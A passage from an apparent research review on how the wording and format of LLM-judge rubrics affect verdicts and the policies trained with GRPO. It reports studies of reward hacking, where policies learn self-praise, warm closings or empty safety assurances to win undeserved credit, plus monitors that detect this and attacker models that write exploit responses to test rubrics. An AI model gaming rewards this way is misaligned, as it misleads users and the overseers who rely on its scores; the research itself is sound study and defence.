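The agreement scores on yes/no questions also make the verdicts look less consistent than they were. Agreement averaged between 0.26 and 0.39, yet the original wording matched the majority of the five wordings in 94.7 percent of cases. Correcting for chance can produce a low score even when most verdicts match. Suppose a judge's verdict is yes for 95 percent of responses under each of two wordings, and the verdicts match 93 percent of the time. Chance alone would produce 90.5 percent agreement, so the score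 is only 0.26. The 94.7 percent figure is slightly inflated because the original wording is one of the five votes, and random answers would match the majority 69 percent of the time.

The low score is the better guide for training. In the example, only three in ten of the responses that fail under one wording also fail under the other. GRPO learns from differences in reward. When nearly every response passes, those differences come from the few failures, so the wording would largely determine which responses training discourages.

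No wording was consistently better. On three datasets with human scores, the best wording improved the correlation with those scores by at most 0.02 over the original. Averaging the scores from all five wordings raised the correlation from 0.42–0.49 to about 0.54, which suggests that the wordings led to different mistakes rather than more or fewer.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a second prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. This is weak evidence because the test had only ten questions and two judges, and the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions.

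### When the safety rules change and when only their layout does

A judge that ignored the criterion would give the same verdict after any rewording, so stable verdicts alone don't show that a judge is applying the criterion. Bagaria and colleagues found a judge that usually kept its verdict even after a model had reversed the criterion. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, therefore tested whether verdicts change when they should and stay the same otherwise. The judges read a record of an AI agent's actions together with written safety rules, then classified the agent's behavior as safe or unsafe.

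Replacing strict rules with lenient ones, such as banning "clear and significant violations" instead of "any violation", changed 32 to 71 percent of verdicts, depending on the judge. Across five judges, 515 of the 516 changed verdicts went from unsafe to safe, so the judges were clearly using the rules.

The other test reworded the rules without changing their meaning. Three annotators checked each rewrite for changes in force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default verdict and threshold. The table shows how often verdicts differed on identical prompts, and how much more often they differed after each kind of rewrite.

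| Judge | Identical prompt | New sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved to the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | +3.5 | +1.1 | +6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | +1.2 | +0.6 | +9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | +10.4 | +5.8 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 |

Moving the exceptions changed 6 to 9 percent of verdicts above the repeat rate for three of the four small judges. It had no such effect on GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model in the test. Han and Kim found a similar weakness when they worded the same rule as a condition and as an exception. Verdicts differed in 11.0 percent of cases in English and 14.9 percent in Korean, though these figures include random variation.

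For every judge, Weng and colleagues' lenient rules changed at least three times as many verdicts as any equivalent rewrite. This suggests that judges react more strongly to real changes than to cosmetic ones, although the paper concludes that the reactions are comparable.

Their results on clear cases are more worrying. Where the strict and lenient human labels agreed, the equivalent rewrites still changed 2.7 to 6.5 percent of the small judges' verdicts above the repeat rate, about as many as on the full set. The effect of rewording was therefore not limited to borderline behavior, such as the moral dilemmas where Huang's leans mattered, perhaps because cases that are clear to people may still be close calls for the judge.

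They also report that 18 to 43 percent of the verdict changes they saw were on clear cases after an equivalent rewrite. That share includes random variation, so it overstates the effect of wording. It was 31 percent for GPT-5.6-sol, even though rewriting changed that model's verdicts no more often than repeating the same wording did.

A changed verdict can be a better one. In one clear case, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, but the judge called its behavior unsafe under the original rules and in all three repeats. Moving the exceptions to the front changed the verdict to safe, although no exception applied. The new verdict appears to be correct.

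Results for one set of rules may not carry over to another. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the four small judges under the original rules and the most affected under a second set. Developers would therefore need to test a judge on their own rubric.

### "Entirely accurate"

People and judges can also apply different standards to the same words. Rao and Callison-Burch compared judges with human raters on answers to everyday questions, using a factuality scale whose top level was "Entirely accurate". The raters chose that level for 50 of 120 answers, while Jev, a classifier that picks from fixed options and writes no explanation, chose it for 12 of 118.

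One answer falsely claimed that an SD card does not need a power supply. Two of the three raters chose "Entirely accurate", while Jev and all three LLM judges chose "Partially accurate". The LLM judges identified the error and applied the words as written. Those two raters may have taken "entirely" to mean the answer was good overall, or they may have missed the error.

This is only a possible explanation, because Rao and Callison-Burch did not change the wording and rerun the judges. It also does not fit Decider, a similar classifier from Perplexity, which gave the top level to 70 of 117 answers, more than the raters did. The scale had four levels, so a yes/no criterion might produce a different gap. But if a literal judge applied "The response is entirely accurate" as a criterion, a response with one trivial slip would get no credit.

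Words such as "some" and "many" may cause similar trouble. For essays by English learners, the grammar levels differed only in how many errors they allowed, from "throughout" to "few or no". Jev and the LLM judges matched the human grade on 0.4 to 19.0 percent of essays, compared with 50.4 percent for a human rater. For cohesion, where the levels named visible features such as transitional words, they matched the human grade on 35.8 to 44.6 percent, close to the human rater's 45.3 percent. The trained raters may have learned how many errors are normal for such students, but the text the judges received did not include this. Nobody tested this explanation directly, and Decider matched about 41 percent of the grammar grades without extra guidance.

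### Misreading a clear criterion and guessing at a vague one

Suppose a criterion requires a response to warn that acetaminophen can strengthen warfarin's effect. If the response never mentions warfarin, a yes verdict is wrong, and a better judge would probably avoid that error. If the criterion instead requires an "adequate" warning and the response has one brief sentence about the risk, there is no correct verdict until someone decides what counts as adequate, and using a better judge doesn't remove that ambiguity.

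*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes such a case from the Thai bar exam. Three human examiners and three LLM judges all noticed that a candidate had omitted a particular legal citation. One examiner graded the answer strictly, the other two put it in an upper band, and the judges put it in the middle. The same split appeared on all three disputed answers to that question. The grading rules do not cover this omission, so the judges' measured accuracy depends on which examiner's grade counts as correct.

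Asking a judge the same question again cannot reveal such guessing. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but often disagreed with one another. They agreed most on criteria with visible evidence, such as whether a response refused a request. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's rubric for political bias, which uses terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints". Political traditions define these terms differently, but a judge has to settle on one meaning to give a verdict.

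Suppose 40 percent of responses meet both a strict and a lenient reading of a criterion, 30 percent meet only the lenient one, and 30 percent meet neither. A judge that always applies the strict reading is perfectly consistent, and it is also perfectly accurate if the author meant that reading. But if the author meant the lenient one, the judge denies credit to 43 percent of the responses that deserve it, and the criterion has only 57 percent of its intended influence in training. The judge gives the same verdicts in both cases, so only the author's labels could show which reading they intended.

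Han and Kim included 36 such cases, in which a client only hinted at a situation that a criterion treated as an exception, such as having asked for advice. GPT-5.4 nano followed the literal wording in about 90 percent of its verdicts, while the two Gemini judges did so about half the time. Either verdict is consistent with a correct reading of the conversation.

Rewriting a vague criterion may only replace one guess with another. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, clarifying the rubrics for news summaries raised agreement among the judges by 0.069, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but did not bring them closer to human experts. Rewriting an equal number of other parts of the rubrics had almost no effect, so the procedure had found wording that mattered. On HealthBench, clarification brought the judges no closer to one another or to the experts. If the judges had only been misreading clear instructions,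 clarification should have brought them closer to the experts.

A rubric can also be vague about how its criteria combine. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) considers rubrics that list several qualities, such as safety and brevity, without stating which should take priority when they conflict. A judge comparing two responses then has to choose its own priorities, usually without stating them. Fixed weights avoid this when the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, but not when it rates the whole response from 1 to 10 or when a single criterion asks for an answer that is "complete but concise".

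## What policies learn when the judge's verdicts are biased

Most of the evidence so far concerns judges. What policies learn from their verdicts has been inferred from the error model, which predicts that GRPO ignores a bias shared by every response but reinforces any feature that gets undeserved credit. To test this, researchers have to change the judge, train a policy and see what it does differently. Several groups did this in 2026, although none set out to compare equivalent wordings.

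### A known bias added to the reward

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows how good each response really is, so it is hard to tell what a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a bias of their own. Their training environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One applies the rubric in the usual way and gives a clean score between 0 and 1. The other only checks whether the response has a certain feature, such as praise for itself, and the reward includes a bonus if it does:

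$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha \, b_{\text{target}}$$

Here b_target is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus, which is 0.5 in the main runs. The software records the clean score and the bonus separately, so the researchers can see whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from the bonus. The clean score still comes from an LLM, but when two of the researchers regraded responses from 24 training steps, their scores differed from it by only 0.095 on average.

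Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. In each run, the judge was biased toward one of four features: certain words, a warm closing phrase, self-praise, or a rigid three-part layout. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

| Training data | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
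|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Favored words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Three-part layout | none | – | – |
| VerInstruct | Favored words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Warm closing | none | – | – |

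The onset is the first step at which two measures both pass their thresholds: the average gap between the biased and clean rewards, and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature. Wang and colleagues tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common resulting step. The gap equals α times the share of all responses that earn the bonus, so their gap thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12 are reached when 16 to 24 percent of responses earn it. The onset therefore marks when the feature becomes common, and quality may start to fall at a different step.

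Policies trained on biased rewards scored lower on benchmarks than those trained on the clean reward. Training with the clean reward raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1, well below the starting score, and the other two biases removed most of the gain. The VerInstruct policies were tested on IFBench, which measures instruction following. The untrained model scored 31.7 and the cleanly trained one 33.3, and all three hacked policies scored lower than both. Each setting was run only once, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the 11-point gap between the clean and self-praise policies on HealthBench is unlikely to be.

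This could easily have gone unnoticed on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares chat responses, the VerInstruct policy that had learned to praise itself scored higher (10.5) than the cleanly trained one (8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluating model rewards some of the same patterns.

### Why some biases take hold sooner

Wang and colleagues explain the timing by how often each feature coincides with a good answer. For the first 60 steps, before any hacking, they calculated the odds that a successful response (one with a clean score above 0.5) has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 10 percent of successful responses and 17 percent of unsuccessful ones praised themselves, this odds ratio would be about 0.54, close to the measured values for self-praise.

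At an odds ratio of 1, the rubric score neither encourages nor discourages the feature. Above 1, GRPO reinforces the feature along with the good answers that contain it, and below 1, the rubric score works against the bonus. Within each dataset, hacking began later when the odds ratio was lower. However, only one of the six ratios is clearly above 1, so the runs mostly show that hacking begins late when a feature is more common in bad answers.

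The odds ratio clearly separates self-praise from the other features, but it doesn't reliably predict which of the others will take hold sooner. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and report that the pattern held. But in both repeats, the layout bias on VerInstruct had a higher ratio than the favored words on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87) and still took hold much later. The ratios also shift by up to 0.15 depending on whether they cover 30 steps or 60.

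How common a feature is at the start of training probably matters too, as it did when Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an arithmetic checker, but the odds ratio doesn't account for it. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity explains the two runs without hacking, because a policy can't get a bonus for something it almost never writes.

After the onset, the feature usually became at least 40 percent more common within 100 steps. The three-part layout was the exception. It took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent prevalence at all three bonus sizes, whereas the favored words on HealthBench went from 20 to 60 percent in under 30 steps. To find out why, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each pattern. It produced the favored words every time, the warm closing 98.7 percent of the time and self-praise 95 percent, but the layout only 66 percent. GRPO has fewer successes to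 reinforce when the policy rarely gets a pattern right. This explanation is plausible but not established, because it rests on a single bias in a single dataset.

A change in question wording probably shifts rewards much less than the bonuses tested in CHERRL. A bonus of 0.5 is worth 11 points on the 22-point sodium bicarbonate rubric, more than its two most heavily weighted criteria together. Suppose a rewording raises the chance of an undeserved yes on one 5-point criterion from 0.70 to 0.85 for responses with some feature. That adds only 0.034 to their average reward, about a ninth of the smallest bonus in CHERRL. A weaker bias may still have an effect, but take longer. On HealthBench, the favored words reached 20 percent prevalence at step 80 with a bonus of 1.0, step 93 with 0.5 and step 139 with 0.3. But nobody has tested bonuses as small as a wording effect is likely to be.

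CHERRL also provides some evidence on whether developers could notice hacking from their training logs. Wang and colleagues gave an LLM agent the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the breakdown into clean score and bonus. The agent found the hacking in all six runs. Its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of an 82-step error on the layout bias. It compared early responses with late ones to find patterns that had spread, then searched the steps in between for the onset. Two simpler monitors that examined fixed checkpoints one at a time found nothing in three of the six runs.

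### Changing how the judge reports its verdicts

Developers can unintentionally change a judge's errors by changing the format of its answers. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tests three such changes. By default, the judge sees one criterion per call, writes a critique and then answers yes or no. The researchers replaced the yes/no verdict with a rating from 0 to 10, moved the critique after the verdict, or put all the criteria in one call. They trained two small policies (Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B) under two judges (Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B) in medicine and science, with two test sets for each subject. The larger GPT-OSS-120B scored all 16 comparisons per change from 0 to 1.

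The researchers report standard deviations over repeated runs. The last column below counts the differences larger than the sum of the two standard deviations, which is a rough but fairly demanding test.

| Comparison | Better on average in | Average gain | Clear differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating instead of yes/no | 10 of 16 | 0.007 | 4 for ratings, 1 for yes/no |
| Verdict before critique instead of after | 12 of 16, with 2 ties | 0.009 | 5 for verdict first, 1 for critique first |
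| Single-criterion instead of batched calls | 10 of 16 | 0.008 | 6 for single, none for batched |

Most of the differences are within the noise, and the win counts make the results look stronger than they are. The 16 comparisons come from eight training set-ups, each tested twice, and all three rows use the same default runs, so a poor default run could affect every row. The advantage of single-criterion calls is the most convincing, because none of the clear differences favours batching. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, ratings and verdict-first judging each did better on three of four test sets, and batching did better on two of four. These results come from the best checkpoint of each run and have no standard deviations.

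All five clear gains from putting the verdict first occurred with the 3-billion-parameter judge. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it. A variant with no critique had the best score in only three of the 16 cases, counting ties, so removing the critique was not generally as good as moving it after the verdict.

The researchers also recorded how often responses in a group tied. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight set-ups, and the researchers think this is why ratings trained better policies. Batching increased the share, especially with the small judge on science questions. For Qwen3-1.7B, tied pairs rose from 26 to 64 percent, and groups in which all eight responses tied rose from 3 to 34 percent. A third of the groups therefore gave GRPO no training signal, yet the policy's scores fell only from 0.558 to 0.547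 on one test set and from 0.516 to 0.494 on the other.

In another case, ties seem not to have mattered. When GPT-OSS-20B judged medical responses from Qwen3-1.7B, removing the written critiques raised the share of fully tied groups from 6 to 39 percent, but the trained policy scored slightly higher. Putting the verdict first also increased ties under the small judge, where it helped the policies most. The tie rates cover only the first 80 steps of one run per set-up, so they may not describe the rest of training. Even so, fewer ties can't be the whole reason one format trains better policies than another.

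The researchers claim that more accurate judging does not always train a better policy. They measured accuracy by comparing the judges' verdicts with a majority vote of three stronger models. With GPT-OSS-20B, switching to ratings lowered the judge's accuracy in all four set-ups, yet the resulting policies did better in seven of eight comparisons.

Part of the drop in accuracy may come from how it was measured. A yes/no verdict is correct if it matches the majority, while a rating loses accuracy in proportion to its distance from the stronger models' average, so a 7 against an average of 9 counts as 0.8. The same opinions expressed as yes or no would probably have matched completely. For the other two changes, accuracy and policy quality tended to move together. Batching lowered accuracy in seven of eight set-ups and tended to produce worse policies. Verdict-first judging was the most accurate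 of the three critique formats in five of eight set-ups and tended to produce better policies.

There is still good reason to expect that a more accurate judge won't always be more useful for training. Accuracy counts every error equally, but errors that shift every reward in a group equally cancel out in GRPO. Putting the verdict first made judges credit more responses, including some that didn't deserve it, without any evident harm to the policies. We would expect this if much of the extra credit was spread evenly within each group.

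The only result linking the order of criteria to a training experiment comes from batching. In batched calls, the 3-billion-parameter judge gave more yes verdicts at every position, with much larger increases in the early and middle positions than near the end. The criteria were always in the same order, so the same ones got the largest increases each time. GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts changed far less. Batching also increased ties, reduced accuracy and came with a shorter explanation of penalty criteria, so it is impossible to tell how much of the policies' loss was due to position.

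### Credit for length and for empty assurances

Different judges can also teach a policy different behavior when the rubric stays the same. *QUBRIC* (2026) describes policies trained on identical prompts and rubrics under different judges. A 32-billion-parameter judge was competitive with a 235-billion-parameter judge and a Claude Sonnet model. But the Sonnet judge rewarded longer responses, a bias nobody had deliberately introduced, and the policy trained on its verdicts reached the maximum output length more often.

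Fan and Yoon studied a more specific failing they call vacuous credit, in which the judge gives credit for empty assurances, generic safety advice or defensive qualifications even though the response lacks the required information or action. In their deletion test, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini usually kept giving credit after the required content was deleted. They also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of these models as the judge, and had three stronger models grade the results on separate test conversations.

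With both judges, the training reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger models fell. Fan and Yoon counted a criterion as met only if all three models agreed, which makes the panel strict, and they used a different prompt from the one in training. The size of the gap between the two curves therefore means little, but these choices don't explain why the curves move in opposite directions. In a separate audit, the weight of fully satisfied requirements fluctuated but declined overall. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once and plotted the results without printing the values.

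The audit found vacuous credit throughout training but did not show that it kept growing. If it stayed level, it cannot explain the rising reward by itself. Other undeserved credit probably contributed, such as credit for partly met compound criteria in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. Fan and Yoon's analysis of individual groups shows how vacuous credit can misdirect training, since removing one undeserved award can turn a response's advantage from positive to negative.

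Their method, MetaRubric, scores each criterion three times, for whether the response satisfies it, contains the required content, and has support for what it states. The lowest of the three scores counts:

$$\rho_k = \min\left(u_k^{\text{sat}},\, u_k^{\text{cov}},\, u_k^{\text{sup}}\right)$$

An empty assurance therefore earns nothing if the judge flags the content as missing, even if it would otherwise have marked the criterion as satisfied. Removing both these checks and a cap on the reward for unsupported claims lowered scores by 1.2 points on HealthBench-Hard (a difficult subset of HealthBench) and 2.6 points on a benchmark of questions about dental X-rays. This suggests that unsupported credit harms the policy, though the size of the effect is uncertain with only one run each.

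### Policies trained on rewritten criteria

These biases were all either introduced on purpose or came from the judge or its answer format. Nobody in the rubric literature appears to have trained policies on two equivalent wordings of the same criteria while keeping the judge and the weights fixed.

Researchers have come close to testing how the wording of a judge's prompt affects what policies learn. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) paraphrases a rubric and reverses the order of its criteria, but measures only how the scores change. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* includes strict, neutral and permissive instructions for the judge, but trains policies only with the neutral ones.

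The closest experiment is in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which rewrites criteria during training to reduce ties. In its method, CoCA, a model makes a criterion stricter if all responses meet it and easier if none do, even when the policy can see the rubric. The model changes only the criterion's text and keeps its weight and polarity. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, then regrades the responses on the new text.

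CoCA has two other components. Self-distillation trains the policy to write without the rubric the way it writes when it can see the rubric, and GRPO is applied to responses written with the rubric in view. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B with and without the rewriting on two medical benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and LLMEval-Med.

| Other components in use | HealthBench-Hard, original → rewritten | LLMEval-Med, original → rewritten |
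|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 → 46.3 | 49.9 → 48.7 |
| Self-distillation | 42.4 → 45.0 | 50.5 → 51.1 |
| Both | 43.1 → 46.9 | 51.0 → 52.8 |

Changing only the text of the criteria thus raised the HealthBench-Hard score by 2.6 to 4.4 points, with mixed effects on LLMEval-Med. The gains probably don't depend on one particular judge, because the full method beat ordinary rubric training by 4.8 to 5.5 points on HealthBench-Hard when three other models graded the responses. These results are the best evidence that the text of a criterion can affect what a policy learns. But the rewriting deliberately changes how much a response must do to earn credit, so the results reveal little about two wordings that are supposed to mean the same thing, where any effect would come from the judge's mistakes.

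MetaRubric also rewrites criteria, in principle without changing what they require. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become a requirement to ask where the patient lives. Each revision must improve agreement with a reference panel and pass a check of its meaning. Fan and Yoon report that 45 percent of the HealthBench criteria changed at least once and that the average criterion grew from 40.8 to 46.3 words. That is hard to reconcile with their printed settings, which allow at most one revision per stage of training.

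They then trained a new copy of Qwen3-4B on the final rubric without revising it further. The new copy scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 8.8 for the untrained model, 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric, and 13.0 for the full method. It also did worse than ordinary GRPO on the dental benchmark, at 21.8 against 23.2. So the clearer wording was no improvement when the policy trained on it from the start. But the final rubric also had different weights, and other parts of the training may have differed, so this isn't a clean test of wording either. Fan and Yoon think the revisions helped because each addressed the mistakes the policy was making at the time.

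*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the size of the rubric instead. Policies trained on the largest of four rubrics did best on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, and those trained on the smallest did best on three tests of expert knowledge. But policies trained on the second-smallest rubric did worst on ResearchQA by eight points, so a steady effect of size is doubtful. Larger rubrics also contain different criteria, so the results don't isolate the effect of length.

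### From wording to policy, link by link

A survey effect matters in training only if the wording changes verdicts, the changed verdicts change how responses compare, and the policy learns something different as a result. The table shows which of these steps researchers have measured for each effect.

| Effect in surveys | Wording → verdict | Verdict → reward | Reward → policy |
|---|---|---|---|
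| Acquiescence | Measured with flipped pairs | Inferred; an even lean should cancel | Inferred |
| Errors on negated questions | Measured with same-meaning pairs | Inferred | Inferred |
| Double-barreled questions | Measured by splitting criteria | Measured as changes in total scores | Wrong credit measured during training; effect of splitting inferred |
| Order of questions | Measured by shuffling criteria | Ties measured for batching; order inferred | Measured for batching; order inferred |
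| Order of answers | Measured, mostly on rating scales | Top-ranked response measured on rating scales | Inferred |
| Equivalent rewording | Measured with paraphrases | Inferred | Measured only for changes in strictness |

The inferences in the middle column are the safest, because software calculates the reward from the verdicts by a known formula. Their weak point is the error rates they rely on. Researchers usually measure these on a fixed set of responses, but a policy shifts its responses during training toward whatever earns credit. With Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, for example, the undeserved share of new credit grew during training. A wording that looks harmless on the untrained policy's responses might therefore cause more errors later in training.

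The last column is less certain, especially for some effects. The evidence is strongest for compound criteria, because policies wrongly received credit during training when they met only part of a criterion. But no one has trained a second policy on the same criteria after splitting them, so it is unclear how much harm the compound wording caused.

No experiment has tested acquiescence by comparing two judges that differ only in how readily they say yes. The prediction that a bias toward yes cancels out if it affects all responses equally is based on the algebra and on indirect evidence, such as the verdict-first results. A bias that mostly affects borderline responses would not cancel out, but its effect on a policy hasn't been measured either.

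The evidence on negation comes from a comparison Mahmoud and colleagues made for another purpose. Training raised the share of criteria the policy satisfied from 27.6 to 42.5 percent when the criteria asked for something to be present, but lowered it from 51.6 to 49.6 percent when they asked for something to be absent. This difference could arise without any judge error on negated wording. The absence criteria carried only 8.6 percent of the weight, and the responses became much longer, which gave the policy more chances to include something it should have left out.

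*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* assesses the evidence similarly. It treats judges' sensitivity to prompts as established, but describes the idea that policies exploit gaps in a rubric's language as its own synthesis of the literature. It lists training on several formulations of a rubric as an untested way to make the reward more robust.

A direct test of two wordings looks computationally feasible. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, HealthBench scores typically had a standard deviation of about 0.005 across repeated runs. With that much noise, five runs on each wording would probably be enough to detect a difference of 0.01. Wang and colleagues used about 2,000 GPU-hours for what appear to be 14 training runs, so ten runs of a similar size would take around 1,400. It may be harder to ensure that the two wordings mean the same thing.

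## Writing and scoring criteria to reduce wording effects

Without training experiments that compare equivalent wordings, developers must choose remedies mainly from evidence about judges. They can revise a criterion before training, change how the judge answers it, change how software combines the verdicts, or vary the reward during training. None of these fixes every error, and some make a different error worse.

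### Auditing criteria before training

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, present an audit for reusable rubrics, whose criteria apply to many different prompts. The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering yes or no. The audit covers four properties:

- Structure: whether a criterion measures one thing, is free of contradictions, depends only on what the judge can see, describes concretely what earns a high or low score, and has clear limits. Three models vote on each point.
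- Reliability: whether different judges agree, whether one judge repeats its own verdicts, and whether scores stay in the same order after a paraphrase.
- Fit with preferences: whether a judge using the rubric picks the response that people preferred.
- Resistance to fooling: how often a bad response, written to exploit the criterion, gets a high score.

For the fooling test, an attacker model sees the criterion and writes 500 responses meant to score well while violating its purpose. The judge scores them, and a third model, which doesn't see the scores, decides which of the high-scoring responses are exploits. The Verified Fool Rate is the share of attacks that succeed:

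$$\text{VFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{score}_i \ge 7]\; e_i$$

N is the number of attacks, and e_i is 1 if the third model calls response i an exploit and 0 if it doesn't.

Roy and colleagues audited rubrics from six methods, and no method did best on every measure. Agreement between judges didn't reliably show whether bad responses could exploit a rubric. Rubrics from a method called Inverse CAI had an agreement score of 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but 52 percent of attacks on them succeeded. Auto-Rubric's rubrics had a lower agreement score, 0.32, but only 30 percent of attacks on them succeeded. Criteria that passed more of the five structural checks also didn't always predict human preferences better. AutoRule's criteria passed an average of 2.1 checks, and a judge using them predicted human preferences 68.2 percent of the time. PReMISE's criteria passed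 an average of 4.2 but reached only 65.0 percent.

A model repairs a criterion by rewriting it using a fixed list of seven edits. One edit replaces an abstract quality with something observable, so "Shows good reasoning ability" becomes a requirement to identify assumptions, derive intermediate steps and draw conclusions that follow. Another lists things that earn no credit, such as headings without content. The software accepts a rewrite only if it lowers the fool rate without lowering reliability on separate data. On average, the fool rate fell from 46.4 to 36.0 percent, while agreement between judges fell from 0.531 to 0.519.

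The repairs closed loopholes but barely changed how the judge responded to paraphrases. The correlation between scores under different paraphrases was 0.60 before the repairs and 0.61 after. Accuracy at predicting human preferences stayed at 65 percent. A different repair, dropping criteria on which the preferred response didn't usually win, raised accuracy to 68.6 percent, but judges with no rubric did about as well. In the five settings with a usable comparison, the rubric's effect ranged from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 1.7.

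The fool rates are approximate. In a check of 42 high-scoring responses, the third model had flagged 22, but people judged 6 of those to be good. Roy and colleagues also did not train any policies on the repaired rubrics. At 500 attacks per criterion, the method suits a reusable rubric of 20 criteria, but HealthBench's 48,000 criteria would need 24 million.

RubricArmor is a cheaper test for rubrics written for a single prompt. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of a rubric that checks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France. A response that does so but places Paris in Asia gets full marks. RubricArmor looks for such responses and repairs the rubric in a loop:

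1. An attacker model writes a response that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. The judge grades it. If it gets full marks, another model checks that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The judge regrades the response. The revision stands only if the score falls and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria are intact.

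The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops after three without an accepted revision. Rubrics written by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked the better of two responses 70.1 percent of the time before the repairs and 77.1 percent after. When the attacker only described possible defects, without writing a response, accuracy reached only 71.7 percent. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain came mostly from changing what the criteria required.

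The researchers then trained three small policies with GRPO on 2,000 prompts. Training with repaired rather than unrepaired rubrics raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 18.2 to 24.3 percent for Qwen2.5-3B, but only from 41.7 to 42.4 percent for Qwen3-4B. These results don't isolate the effect of wording, because the repairs also add missing requirements.

RubricArmor's main weakness is that false refusals, where the judge wrongly rejects a good response, never trigger a repair, because the attacker looks only for bad responses that pass. Repeated tightening could make false refusals more common, and only the reviewing model guards against that.

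### Asking the question both ways

Auditing the text of the criteria does not remove the judge's own bias toward yes or no. Suppose a judge passes a response 90 percent of the time when asked whether it complies with a criterion, and 60 percent of the time when asked whether it violates the criterion, where "no" is a pass. The average of 75 percent estimates how well the response does, and the 30-point gap reflects the bias. If the judge says yes 15 points too often on both questions, its pass rate rises by 15 points on the first and falls by 15 on the second, so the bias cancels in the average.

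The next table applies this to a judge that, on either question, wrongly answers yes 30 percent of the time and no 10 percent of the time.

| Chance of a pass | Asked "complies" | Asked "violates" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response meets the criterion | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Response does not meet it | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Difference | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If half the responses meet the criterion, the average score is 0.60 on the first question, 0.40 on the second and the correct 0.50 when the two are combined. The correction matters to a developer who reports the score or keeps only responses above a threshold. But GRPO depends on the difference between responses, which is 0.60 in every column. A second verdict does reduce random error, but asking the same question twice would too.

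Averaging scores from the original and reversed questions can help GRPO when the lean is strongest on borderline responses, as Huang found for moral dilemmas. In the earlier example of a judge leaning toward "no", moving from a clear failure to a borderline response raised the chance of credit by 26 points, and moving from borderline to a clear success raised it by 68. If the judge leans equally toward "no" on the reversed question, the averaged score rises by 47 points at each step, almost the same as without a lean.

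The method works only if the judge interprets both forms correctly. If it always reads "violates" as "complies", good and bad responses both average 0.50, so the criterion has no influence. Averaging also does not correct for leniency, because a lenient judge passes the response on both questions.

A judge with a gap of zero can still have a preference, because a preference against the word "yes" can cancel out a preference for the affirmative verdict. In two of Huang's settings, Claude Sonnet 5 had contrasts of only +0.07 and +0.12 on yes/no questions, but when the answers were letters, its preference for the affirmative verdict was +0.26 and +0.32. Developers should therefore test the judge in the answer format it will use in training.

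Asking both questions doubles the number of verdicts. For the medical data of Gunjal and colleagues, that would add about $880 to each pass at GPT-5.6 Luna's prices. Calibration, a cheaper alternative, estimates a judge's preference for one answer and corrects for it, for example by requiring a higher probability of "yes". Hasan and colleagues note that this can often remove a yes/no bias. But subtracting the same amount from every response's reward would make no difference to GRPO.

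### Why more votes from one judge may not help

Majority voting makes a judge's most common answer even more common, whether or not that answer is right. With five independent votes that each have a 30 percent chance of wrongly crediting a response, the majority wrongly credits it 16 percent of the time. If each vote has a 70 percent chance of that error, the majority makes it 84 percent of the time.

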